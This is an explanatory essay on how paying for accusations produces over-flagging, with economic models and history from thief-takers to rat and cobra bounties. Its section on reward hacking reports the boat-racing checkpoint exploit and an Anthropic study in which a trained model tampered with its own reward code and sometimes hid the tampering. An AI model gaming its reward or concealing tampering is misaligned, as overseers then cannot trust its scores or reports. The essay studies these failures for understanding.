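# How rewards for accusations distort what AI systems and people report

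## What does it mean to pay for accusations, and where does the payout miss its aim?

To pay for accusations is to reward someone for reporting that something or somebody is at fault. Software companies do it when they offer a bounty for each security bug that an outsider finds and the company can confirm. Governments do it when they let an auditing firm keep a share of the overpayments it recovers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they train one model to find mistakes in another model's answers and raise the first model's score for each mistake it points out. Faults are hard to spot and tedious to look for, and a payer who can't look everywhere can use rewards to get other people to help.

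Payment for an accusation depends on someone's decision about whether it is right, because nobody can pay for "faults found" directly. If that decision is sometimes wrong, or if only some results affect the payment, an accuser can earn more by serving the payer worse.

### A thousand outputs, fifty faults

Suppose an AI system has answered 1,000 customer questions and 50 of the answers are faulty. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which something is wrong, is then 5%. An *accuser* (a person, a company or another AI system) goes through the answers and raises *flags*, which are claims, true or false, that a particular output, act or person is faulty or guilty. A *reviewer*, which can be a person, a test or a model, accepts or rejects each flag. The accuser gets a *payout* of $10 for every correct flag. Assume for now that the reviewer never errs.

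Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain faults. A careful accuser raises 50 flags, of which 40 are true. Her *precision*, the share of her flags that are true, is 80%. Her *recall*, the share of the real faults that she flagged, is also 80%. The two figures match because she raised as many flags as there were faults. A second accuser flags all 1,000 outputs without reading them. His recall is 100%, but his precision is only 5%, because the precision of anyone who flags everything equals the base rate of faults.

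| | Careful accuser | Accuser who flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 50 | 1,000 |
| True flags | 40 | 50 |
| False flags | 10 | 950 |
| Precision | 80% | 5% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Payout at $10 per correct flag | $400 | $500 |

The accuser who did no work earns $100 more. This can happen even with a good reviewer, since every dollar went to a true accusation. The problem is that his 950 *false flags* (flags on outputs with nothing wrong with them) cost him nothing. How sure an accuser should be before flagging an output depends on what a false flag costs, and when it costs nothing, he doesn't need any grounds for suspicion.

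The second accuser found all 50 faults, but the extra ten were expensive once the reviewer's checks are counted. If each check costs $2, the careful accuser's 40 faults cost the payer $500 in all, or $12.50 each. The second accuser's 50 faults cost $2,500, so the ten extra faults cost $200 each. Even a payer willing to spend that much has no use for this accuser, because a list of everything gives no hint of where to look. The payer could have sent all 1,000 outputs to the reviewer directly and kept the $500 in rewards. *Over-flagging* means raising flags on evidence too weak to justify the burden on reviewers and the accused, and the accused may bear more of it. If the 1,000 outputs were 1,000 people claiming a benefit, 950 of them would be under suspicion for no reason.

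If the reviewer accepts every true flag but also mistakenly accepts one false flag in ten, the careful accuser ends up with 41 accepted flags and $410. The other accuser has 145 accepted flags and $1,450, and nearly two thirds of his accepted flags are false. The payer's *target* is to find real wrongdoing and have less of it in future, but the payout depends on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. Here the proxy is the number of accepted flags, which has become a poor measure of the real wrongdoing found. It also doesn't reward prevention. An accuser paid $10 a fault earns nothing from a fault that never happens, so both accusers would lose income if the AI system improved.

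### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Three writers described this kind of gap in the 1970s, mostly in settings far from accusations. The Bank of England had asked one of them, its adviser Charles Goodhart, to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. His estimates suggested that it was, and the Bank used them as one argument for its 1971 switch from direct limits on lending to reliance on interest rates. Within a couple of years of his estimates, demand for money no longer followed the pattern he had found.

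In a later memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributed much of this to the banks. Free to compete, they bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. Doing so adds to the measured money supply even though nobody has bought or built anything. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. This led to what he called a "jocular footnote", which said that whenever a government tries to use an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". He wrote it for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, whose bibliography identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first paper to mention the law.

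The best-known wording came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern recast it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan leaves out a point from Goodhart's footnote, that the regularity did hold before anyone tried to use it for control. Similarly, the number of flags a tester raises may track the number of faults very well for years, which is what tempts a manager to start paying by the flag.

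Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a broader claim, now known as Campbell's law. He presented a version of it in 1974. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator become. The indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

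One of Campbell's cases, taken from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, comes close to a market in accusations. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. The more unsolved burglaries a burglar caught in the act confessed to, the lighter the sentence he could get, and Skolnick believed that many such confessions were to crimes the man had not committed. This distorted both the clearance rate and sentencing. Campbell took such evidence seriously but conceded that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

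In his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations that rewarded one kind of behaviour and expected another. His example from medicine is in effect about flags. Doctors seldom suffer for declaring a healthy patient sick but may end up in court for declaring a sick patient healthy, so they lean towards the first mistake. The payer in the example above rewards correct flags (A) and hopes for discernment (B).

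Kerr's remedy was to reward the behaviour the organisation wants. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects instead that much of the later literature on accounting and control reduced Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay, and came to treat measuring and paying as enough to get the desired behaviour. Both points have some force here. Paying for correct flags while hoping for restraint can work with an accuser who has professional standards or a reputation to protect, but not with one whose conduct depends only on the payout, which may be the case when the accuser is a machine.

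How much damage should a payer expect? A simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) helps. It treats the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

With the fallible reviewer, G is the number of true flags accepted and ξ is the number of false flags accepted, so the accuser who flags everything gets M = 50 + 95 = 145. A payer who rewards top scores selects cases where M is very high. In those cases, Goodhart's law is very weak if ξ follows a normal distribution, the bell curve on which extreme values are very rare. The law is strong if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge achievements. Among the top values, a higher M then goes with a lower G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the law is strong when the expected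 value of the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. There is no Goodhart effect when the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.

Accusations seem to fall at the bad end of this scale. In the example, at most 50 flags can be true, while up to 950 false ones might slip past a reviewer. Neither count follows a power law, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, but the imbalance is similar and gets worse as faults get rarer.

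The size of ξ is one matter and its source another. A taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, separates four kinds of failure, and it is not hard to find accusers for each:

- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal by some error. A payer who picks the accusers with the most accepted flags also picks those whose false flags happened to get through.
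- *Extremal*: the proxy and the goal part company at extreme values. Fifty flags may be a good sign of diligence; a thousand are not.
- *Causal*: pushing on the proxy doesn't move the goal. More flags do not make the outputs any better unless somebody repairs the faults.
- *Adversarial*: somebody games the proxy. An accuser studies what the reviewer accepts and writes flags to suit.

Only the adversarial kind needs an accuser who responds to the payout. The others can afflict a perfectly honest one.

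### Reward hacking

In AI, the same gap is called *reward hacking*, when a trained system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm guided only by that score adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

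*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites a well-known case in which an AI trained on a boat-racing game was rewarded for reaching checkpoints along the course and ended up circling them endlessly without finishing the race. Campbell described a similar case among people in Texarkana, where a school programme paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to test items and defended this by arguing that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

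Anthropic researchers tested whether small cheats lead to larger ones. They trained a model in a series of environments where it could game the score. In the earliest, it could echo a user's political views; in a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, a situation it had never been trained in. It tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials. Training away the early flattery cut the rate substantially, but not to zero.

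The set-up was artificial, as Anthropic stressed. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour and told the models they were in training. So the result is evidence that gaming a score can spread from one task to another, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Researchers can also measure how much true reward a system loses when it is trained on a proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), f(λ) is the true reward a system obtains when trained on the proxy at optimisation pressure λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the true reward peaks at λ\*, the "normalised drop height" is f(1) − f(λ\*). A system whose true reward peaks at 0.8 and finishes at 0.5 has a drop of −0.3. Developers could stop at the peak if they could see the true reward, but they usually see only the proxy, which may still be rising.

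### Four ways to pay for an AI's accusations

When an AI system makes the accusation, "payout" can refer to four quite different arrangements, and findings about one don't readily apply to the others.

In bug bounties, for example, a person may have an AI write a report and then collect the money. The money motivates only the person, since the model would write the same report without it. AI makes accusations easier to write, so someone who could once write two reports in an afternoon can now send fifty, with no more reason than before to check them. But he still has an account and perhaps a reputation to lose, and the payer can ban him.

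Companies also sell flagging as a service, sometimes for a *contingency fee*, a share of the money that their flags recover or save. Their managers respond to the payout, and they control more than a lone bounty hunter does. They can decide how suspicious the software should be, which cases go to a human and whether to contest a rejected flag. The software gains nothing from the fee, but its behaviour can still drift towards whatever earns one because the company keeps adjusting it.

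In training, the reward for an accusation is a number that the algorithm uses to change the model itself. It does this in the same way whether or not the model wants the reward. A bounty hunter may lose interest when the bounty ends, but a model that training has pushed into flagging too much will keep doing so for every later user unless someone retrains it.

Finally, someone can offer to pay the model itself, for instance by promising it money or a donation to charity if it reports misconduct. Such an offer doesn't change the model's parameters. It is text in the model's input, so any effect depends on how the already trained model reacts to such text. Experiments can test whether these offers change what the model reports without settling the disputed philosophical question of whether it has interests that a payment could serve.

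These arrangements can overlap. A company paid a contingency fee may train its model on the flags its client accepted, so the client's money indirectly becomes a reward signal. The remedies still differ, though. A *clawback*, which takes back a payout when someone later overturns the flag, gives a person or a company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't change a trained model unless the developer trains it again with a penalty for the overturned flag.

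## Why does paying per flag produce too many flags?

Anyone who looks for faults will find a few cases that are plainly wrong, some that look odd, and many more that are probably fine. An accuser who cares only about money flags a case whenever flagging it earns more, on average, than it costs. If filing is nearly free, such an accuser may flag every case.

### The accuser's rule

Let p be the probability, in the accuser's own estimate, that a fault is real. If the reviewer accepts the flag, the accuser receives a payout B. If the reviewer rejects it, the accuser pays a penalty L, which may be zero. Filing costs k either way, mostly in time. The reviewer accepts a true flag with probability t and a false one with probability f, so the chance that a given flag succeeds is

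a = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Flagging pays when aB − (1 − a)L − k is greater than zero, which is the same as a > (L + k)/(B + L). Putting in the expression for a and solving for p gives the rule (assuming that the reviewer is at least better than a coin toss at telling the two apart, so that t is larger than f):

p > [(L + k)/(B + L) − f] / (t − f)

The right-hand side is the accuser's threshold. Suppose the payout is $500 and the reviewer accepts 90% of true flags and 2% of false ones.

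| Cost of filing (k) | Penalty for a rejected flag (L) | Threshold for flagging |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | none | about 20% |
| $1 | none | below zero |
| $1 | $100 | about 17% |
| $1 | $424 | about 50% |
| $1 | $500 | about 55% |

When a report takes $100 worth of work and can earn $500, the accuser keeps quiet about anything less than 20% likely to be a real fault. This restraint comes from the effort of writing reports rather than the design of the scheme, so it disappears when a report takes only $1 worth of work. A flag on a case with nothing wrong in it still has a 2% chance of earning $500, which is worth $10 on average, so the accuser makes an average profit of $9. Flagging such cases is profitable on average whenever filing costs less than $10.

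A better reviewer helps less than one might expect. Even if the reviewer never accepted a false flag, an accuser who spends $1 on each report would still file with a 1-in-450 chance of being right (a threshold of 0.22%). Cutting the payout restores the threshold, but it has to fall to about $5 before the accuser is as selective as he was when each report cost $100, and few people will look for hard-to-find faults for $5.

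A penalty can be large enough to deter lies but still too small to prevent many honest accusations that are unlikely to be true. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who knows whether the firm has broken the law. Such an employee files a false claim only if the odds of a wrongful conviction exceed the ratio of the penalty to the reward. They show that a penalty equal to the reward stops false claims without stopping true ones, as long as the court gets each kind of case right more than half the time. In the $500 example, a penalty of just over $9 deters an accuser from filing claims he knows to be false, but it takes a penalty of $424 to deter him from guessing at anything below even odds.

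Buccirossi and colleagues say that false reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes for human whistleblowers, and the model suggests why. Whistleblowers there risk a perjury charge and, often, their careers. They find that when retaliation is a danger, rewards below a certain minimum bring in no reports. In the rule, retaliation is a very large k, which software that writes bug reports doesn't face. An employee who expects retaliation to cost $200 on average, against a $500 reward, needs to be 43% sure before reporting, even with no penalty.

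### The costs that other people pay

The accuser's rule for when to flag counts only the downsides for the accuser. But someone also has to read each flag, true reports wait behind false ones, and the people accused may suffer while they wait for the verdict.

The careful accuser found 40 of the 50 faults with her first 50 flags. If she joins the $500 scheme and flags the other 950 outputs at a cost of $1 each, she can expect about nine accepted true flags, 19 accepted false ones, and a profit of nearly $13,000. If each flag takes two hours to check, the reviewers spend another 1,900 hours, roughly one person's working year, to find nine more faults. A team that clears 25 flags a week would need two weeks for the first 50 flags but 40 weeks for all 1,000. If the flags arrive together and in no particular order, a true one waits about 20 weeks on average, and any security hole it reports stays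 open during that time.

How sure should the accuser be, if he had to take all this into account? Suppose an accepted true flag is worth $1,000 to the payer, each review costs $150, and a false flag does $300 worth of harm to the accused. The payout drops out, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The flag is then worth raising if

0.9 × 1,000p > 1 + 150 + 300(1 − p)

which means a p of at least 38%. The accuser's own threshold is below zero, and everything between the two is over-flagging. A penalty of about $270 would bring them into line. These figures are invented, and a payer with cheaper reviews or more dangerous faults would want a lower threshold. If a missed fault could kill someone, flagging on a 1% suspicion may be quite right.

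Economists have studied the reviewer's burden most closely in banking, where banks are fined for missing reports rather than paid for making them. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. They face fines for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) argues that each report makes all the others less useful, a loss that the bank filing it does not bear. Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report. He mentions that one of the people falsely reported for money laundering was Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, who was presumably better able to defend himself than most people who are reported.

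Unlike a penalty, a fee falls on good flags as much as bad ones. Raising the threshold to 50% with a fee alone would require a total filing cost of $230, leaving an accuser who is certain of a fault with an expected $220. Under the $424 penalty, the same accuser would expect about $407.

### What a full queue does to the reviewer

So far t and f have been fixed, but they can change with the number of flags. A reviewer with 40 hours and 40 flags can spend an hour on each. With 400 flags, she has six minutes for each. She may then accept false reports that look professional, which raises f, and dismiss true ones that she has no time to reproduce, which lowers t.

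Suppose that f rises to 10% and t falls to 60%. Without a penalty, the profit on a hopeless flag rises from $9 to $49, while the profit on a certain one falls from $449 to $299. Flooding the queue therefore makes further flooding more profitable and careful work less profitable. Even with the $100 penalty, the threshold falls from 17% to 14%, which lets in more flags and leaves less time for each.

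The loop can also reduce flagging. If the overworked reviewer starts rejecting nearly everything, so that t is 30% and f is 1%, the threshold under the $100 penalty rises to 55%. That would shorten the queue, but an accuser who is certain of a fault would expect to earn $79 instead of $439, and the people who do the most work per report would be the most likely to give up.

This can happen even when reviewers are neither tired nor lazy. In Takáts's model, the government chooses how hard to investigate each transaction, and its optimal effort is proportional to the probability that the transaction is money laundering. Suppose 5% of transactions are laundering and the bank's suspicions are right nine times in ten. If the bank reports only the transactions it finds suspicious, each has a 32% chance of being laundering. If it reports every transaction, the chance is only 5%, so the government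 puts less than a sixth of the effort into each report. It then prosecutes no more laundering than it would have if banks had reported nothing.

Takáts also shows that fines alone can't solve the problem if filing is too cheap. The fine has to be high enough that the bank examines its transactions, but low enough that the bank doesn't report them all. With the figures above, such a fine exists only if examining a transaction costs the bank at most 7.6 times as much as filing a report on it. If filing gets cheaper and examining doesn't, the ratio can pass that limit, and then any fine that makes the bank examine its transactions will also make it report them all.

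The evidence on banks is mixed. Takáts notes that in the United States fines and reports both rose while prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount of laundering stayed stable. This fits his model, but other things also changed in those years, including the country's priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. So pressure to report doesn't necessarily make the reports worse. Inspectors can see how a bank chooses what to report, while fining banks for not reporting doesn't reveal this, which may partly explain why the Italian and American results differ.

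### Paying for the part that can be counted

An accuser is supposed to find suspicious cases and check them before filing. The payer can count flags but usually can't see how much checking went into them. Under the $1 scheme without a penalty, the accuser gains nothing by checking, because he would file whatever he found. With a $100 penalty and a case that looks 30% likely to be a real fault, he would pay up to $62 to find out whether the fault is real before deciding to file.

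*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the general theory. Economists had long treated pay for results as a trade-off between more effort and riskier income for the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several parts, pay also determines which part gets the worker's attention. The harder it is to measure one part, the weaker the incentives should be on any other part that competes with it for the worker's time.

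Their starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is courteous or attentive to detail. An hour spent on either speed or care tires him equally. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends none on care. If a job done without care is worthless to the owner, she does best to offer no bonus, pay a fixed sum and ask for a sensible mix of the two. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so the older explanation for weak incentives, that workers dislike risk, isn't needed.

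They also give a less extreme version, in which the worker puts some effort into the unmeasured task anyway. Applied to flags, the condition for paying nothing per flag is

v₁ ≤ d × v₂

where v₁ is the value to the payer of one more hour spent on filing flags, v₂ is the value of one more hour of checking, and d is the number of hours of checking that the extra hour of filing displaces. If an hour of filing is worth $40, an hour of checking $60, and each extra hour of filing pushes out 48 minutes of checking, the payer gains $40 and loses $48. A payer in that position would do better with a flat wage than with any bounty.

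The people who most need to use a flat wage may be unable to, because it works only if the recipient is willing to work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a job will put in some effort anyway, and may even enjoy it. That is reasonable for a salaried auditor, but much less so for a stranger on the internet, who may take the fixed fee and do nothing. Similarly, a model learns nothing from a training reward that never varies.

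Some evidence from ordinary employment fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. They also note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that firms that use them often watch quality closely. Prendergast (1999), surveying later work on incentives, reports that workers shift their effort towards whatever earns the bonus. None of this evidence is about accusations in particular, but an accuser who skimps on checking seems a clear case of the same shift in effort.

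They also propose splitting the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A payer could pay outsiders for each fault they flag and have salaried staff check the flags. This keeps the bounty from drawing effort away from checking, but it doesn't reduce the number of flags the staff must check.

Flags also differ in value. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied pay based on a measure other than the payer's real objective. He found that such pay generally can't produce the best possible effort, even from someone who doesn't mind risk. He also found that how strong the incentive should be depends on how consistently extra effort raises the measure and the objective at the same time.

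In an invented example, an accuser meets two kinds of file equally often. In a serious file, one unit of effort yields one accepted flag worth $100 to the payer. In a trivial file, the same effort yields five accepted flags worth $4 each. Effort gets harder the more of it he gives, so e units on a file cost him e²/2 dollars. With equal effort on both kinds, a flag is worth $20 on average, so the payer might offer $20 a flag. A unit of effort then earns the accuser $20 in a serious file and $100 in a trivial one, so he puts five times as much work into the trivial files. Together, the payer and accuser end up worse off than if the payer had offered nothing, as they would at any rate above roughly $15 a flag. The best rate is about $7.70 a flag, and even that achieves only 15% of the gain possible if the payer could reward value directly.

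Every flag in this example is true, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. So over-flagging can consist entirely of correct accusations that aren't worth anyone's time.

### The variants of Goodhart's law, applied to flags

The rule explains why an accuser files too many flags, but a count of accepted flags can also mislead a payer in other ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines four kinds of failure, and a payer can do more about some of them than others.

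The *regressional* kind can reward luck alone. Imagine that 1,000 accusers each file 50 false flags, and the reviewer accepts 2% of them. The average accuser gets one flag accepted, but about 18 accusers get four or more. A payer who rewards the accusers with the most accepted flags would pay at least $2,000 each to those 18, who found nothing, and might invite them back as experts. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a payer who knows how noisy the scores are can mark down the highest ones accordingly. Both are right, because marking down the scores corrects the payer's estimate without removing the noise.

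The *extremal* kind is a risk whenever a scheme grows. A payer might measure t and f carefully during a trial with 20 flags a week, then open the scheme to the public and receive 2,000. The 2% error rate from the trial may not hold, because the reviewer then had time to think. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that gives false readings in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* warns that such failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

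With *causal* Goodhart, the payer interferes with the measure itself. Suppose a manager has promised her board 200 confirmed faults this quarter and tells the reviewers to be generous with borderline cases. Accepted flags increase, but the number of real faults found hardly changes. Her instruction also raises f, so every accuser who tracks acceptances learns that weaker flags now pay.

The standard example of *adversarial* Goodhart is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story with some caution about whether it happened. Similarly, a programmer can plant a bug so that a friend can report it. The threshold doesn't prevent this, because the friend knows the bug is real. His p is 100%, so a penalty for rejected flags hardly affects him.

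*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use. The objection has some merit, because the category would include both the programmer who plants a bug and the accuser who flags everything, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant later divided the category in a way that helps. The programmer changes the world to produce more of what the payer counts, which is a "normal cobra effect". The accuser only exploits errors in the count, which is a "non-causal cobra effect". A penalty for rejected flags can deter the accuser, but to deal with the programmer, the payer has to find out where the bug came from.

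### Accusers the rule doesn't describe

Many people don't behave like the accuser in the rule. Some care about their reputation, which the rule can count as a penalty. If a rejected flag carries a 10% risk of a ban, and a ban would cost the accuser $5,000 in future income, he faces an expected penalty of $500. His threshold is then about 55%, even if the payer never fines anybody. The risk of a ban only has this effect if he plans to stay and can't come back under another name.

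Other people dislike accusing the innocent. If an accuser would give $100 not to have made a false accusation, whether or not it succeeded, her threshold at $1 a report is about 17%, almost the same as under a $100 penalty. She is also reluctant to make false flags that the reviewer would accept, which a penalty for rejected flags can't deter. Payment could weaken this reluctance, but Buccirossi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on tax evasion in which rewards made people much more willing to report and showed little sign of crowding out their other motives.

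The more serious weakness is that the rule assumes accusers know p, their probability of being right. Suppose someone believes that her cases are 60% likely to be real faults when the true figure is 5%. Even the $424 penalty doesn't stop her from filing, and she loses about $366 on an average flag. Eventually she may learn or run out of money, but if equally overconfident accusers keep arriving, the reviewer's queue never gets shorter. A high threshold can even select for overconfidence, because some of the people who still file do so only because they overrate their evidence, while careful accusers who underrate theirs don't report real faults.

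The payout may also affect p. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks outright fabrication is unlikely under the American rules but worries that a large bounty could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious". If she is right, raising B both lowers the threshold and makes weak evidence look strong enough to meet it.

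## What have people done when they were paid for accusations?

Governments have paid for accusations for centuries, so we can compare the theory with what happened. Some accusers invented crimes. Others filed so many true complaints that officials had little time for anything else. When governments paid bounties for pests, people found ways to keep up the supply. But two American programmes have paid accusers billions of dollars and seem to have uncovered a good deal of real fraud.

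### Thief-takers and the price of a conviction

In late seventeenth-century England, the public was largely responsible for catching and prosecuting criminals, and victims often didn't bother. From 1692 the government offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how Parliament extended the reward to cover coiners in 1695 and burglars and housebreakers in 1706. From 1720, with some gaps, royal proclamations added £100 for each conviction for street robbery in or around London. One conviction could then bring in £140, at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year.

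People who made a business of paid accusations were known as thief-takers. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, ran an office that returned stolen goods to their owners for a fee, and he was also responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. The two businesses supported each other because he could control thieves by threatening to turn them in. In the early 1720s he became a "thief-maker", staging crimes and arranging for innocent men to take the blame. He was hanged in 1725. Stephen McDaniel's gang was doing the same thing when its exposure in 1754 caused a public scandal.

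Nobody received a reward until a jury had convicted, but the jury could only judge the evidence in front of it. A gang could get around this safeguard by staging a robbery and supplying the victim, a witness or two and somebody to make the arrest. Keeping the roles within a small gang also increased each member's share. Judges normally split each reward among everyone who had helped, with a median of seven people sharing it, and the median share was £8 of a £100 reward and £3 15s of a £40 one. Four men who filled all the parts themselves could have had £35 each from the two rewards together.

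Thief-making was probably uncommon. Few people earned enough from rewards to live on, and Clayton and Shoemaker complain that historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers and too little to everyone else. They studied 2,251 rewards and compared the reward records with court records where both survive. Their findings suggest that exaggeration was a more common problem than thief-making.

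Witnesses got the reward only if the jury convicted on the full charge, which carried the death penalty. Juries often chose a lesser offence, for example by deciding that a robbery had involved no violence, which spared the defendant's life and left the witnesses with nothing. Between 1720 and 1751, juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, found 52.8% of those accused of highway robbery guilty of the full offence, compared with an average of 32.6% for all offences. But if partial verdicts are included, conviction rates for the rewarded crimes weren't especially high. Jurors apparently stayed sceptical about whether the defendant had done anything, while witnesses pushed hard on how serious the crime was, because the reward depended on it. An Old Bailey clerk told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that the rewards probably "warp the minds of witnesses".

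The number of people tried for highway robbery in London was also more than two thirds higher while the £100 reward was on offer than when it had lapsed. Some of the increase may reflect more crime, since the government tended to offer the money when robbery seemed to be getting worse. Nobody knows how many robberies there were or how many of the accused were guilty, so the figures can't be used to separate useful accusations from false ones. The stakes were high for the accused, since London executed 231 people for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking between 1783 and 1787, more than two thirds of all its executions.

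The rewards eventually made true accusations harder to prove. By the 1780s people called them "blood money", and the defence lawyer William Garrow used this against prosecution witnesses. He asked one thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?" The jury acquitted his clients. Parliament abolished the rewards in 1818, partly because it feared perjury and partly because juries were reluctant to convict when a witness stood to gain. Popular resistance to paid informers had also left the Gin Act of 1736 almost totally ineffective, according to London Lives, a history project on the eighteenth-century city.

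### Rat tails and cobras

Bounties on pests have the same weakness as rewards for accusations. The payer wants fewer pests but pays for evidence of dead ones, and people may find an easier way to produce that evidence than reducing the number of pests.

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid workers to kill the rats in the city's sewers. The historian Michael Vann came across the episode in an archive file of more than a hundred sheets of daily totals, and reconstructed it in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018). The workers began by killing a few hundred rats a day in the spring. The daily count reached 20,112 on 21 June, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. The authorities still thought progress was too slow, so they offered the public one cent per rat. People only had to hand in the tail, which saved officials from disposing of the bodies.

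Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. The catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats so they would breed and produce more tails to sell. This was worse for the city than a false claim for a rat that never existed, because each payment left a breeding rat in the sewer. The surviving paperwork is disorganised and incomplete, so there is no good estimate of how many tails came from living rats.

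There is much less evidence for the story of the Indian cobra breeders. It is usually set in Delhi and ends with the breeders releasing their snakes when the payments stopped. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and notes that there is little historical evidence for it. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* reports a search of old newspapers and government files, which found real bounties, mostly in parts of India outside Delhi, and a recurring rumour about them.

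In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas, or threepence, for every venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, and the year's rewards came to £15,728. In May 1873 it halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that people had been breeding snakes, but doubted that anyone would need to, because so much wild land was full of them. By 1877 the government of Bombay treated the idea as almost certain. It argued that a higher reward would "put a premium on breeding them", but it named no breeders.

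Ten years later, the same government asked the naturalists of the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. They thought it highly improbable, and their secretary had never heard of a cobra breeding in captivity. He suspected that the rumour came from people who collected eggs in the wild, kept them until they hatched and claimed the reward if the young were venomous, a practice he approved of.

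Friends of Snakes Society, a snake-rescue organisation that wants the story retired, found no contemporary account of a cobra-breeding operation and no record of a prosecution. Its search can't prove that nobody ever bred cobras for a bounty, but Hanoi is a better example of people producing what a bounty pays for. The Indian records do include some fraud by the officials who reviewed claims, who falsified returns or paid out inflated claims.

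### New York's idling complaints

A recent scheme in New York City has had almost the opposite problem, since most of the accusations seem to be true. Drivers there may not leave an engine running for more than three minutes, or one minute near a school or park. The ban dates from the early 1970s, but the city hardly enforced it for decades. In 2018 the city launched the Citizens Air Complaint Program, which lets anyone film an idling truck or bus and send the video to the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). If the DEP agrees, the case goes to a city tribunal. The person who filmed the vehicle gets 25% of any fine the city collects, usually $87.50 out of $350. The video must run at least three minutes and four seconds, according to Land Line's *NYC's anti-idling 'bounty hunter' program challenged in federal court* (2026), which also repeats a newspaper report that one man has made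 nearly $1 million since 2019.

In 2021 people filed about 30 complaints a day. In 2022 they filed about 134 a day, or nearly 49,000 in all, according to Streetsblog (2023). The NYC Department of Environmental Protection's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* lists 72,053 summonses and about $38 million in penalties for 2023. Supporters of the programme counted more than 118,000 summonses in 2024, according to Streetsblog's *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City* (2026). Complaints and summonses aren't the same thing, but both rose in these figures.

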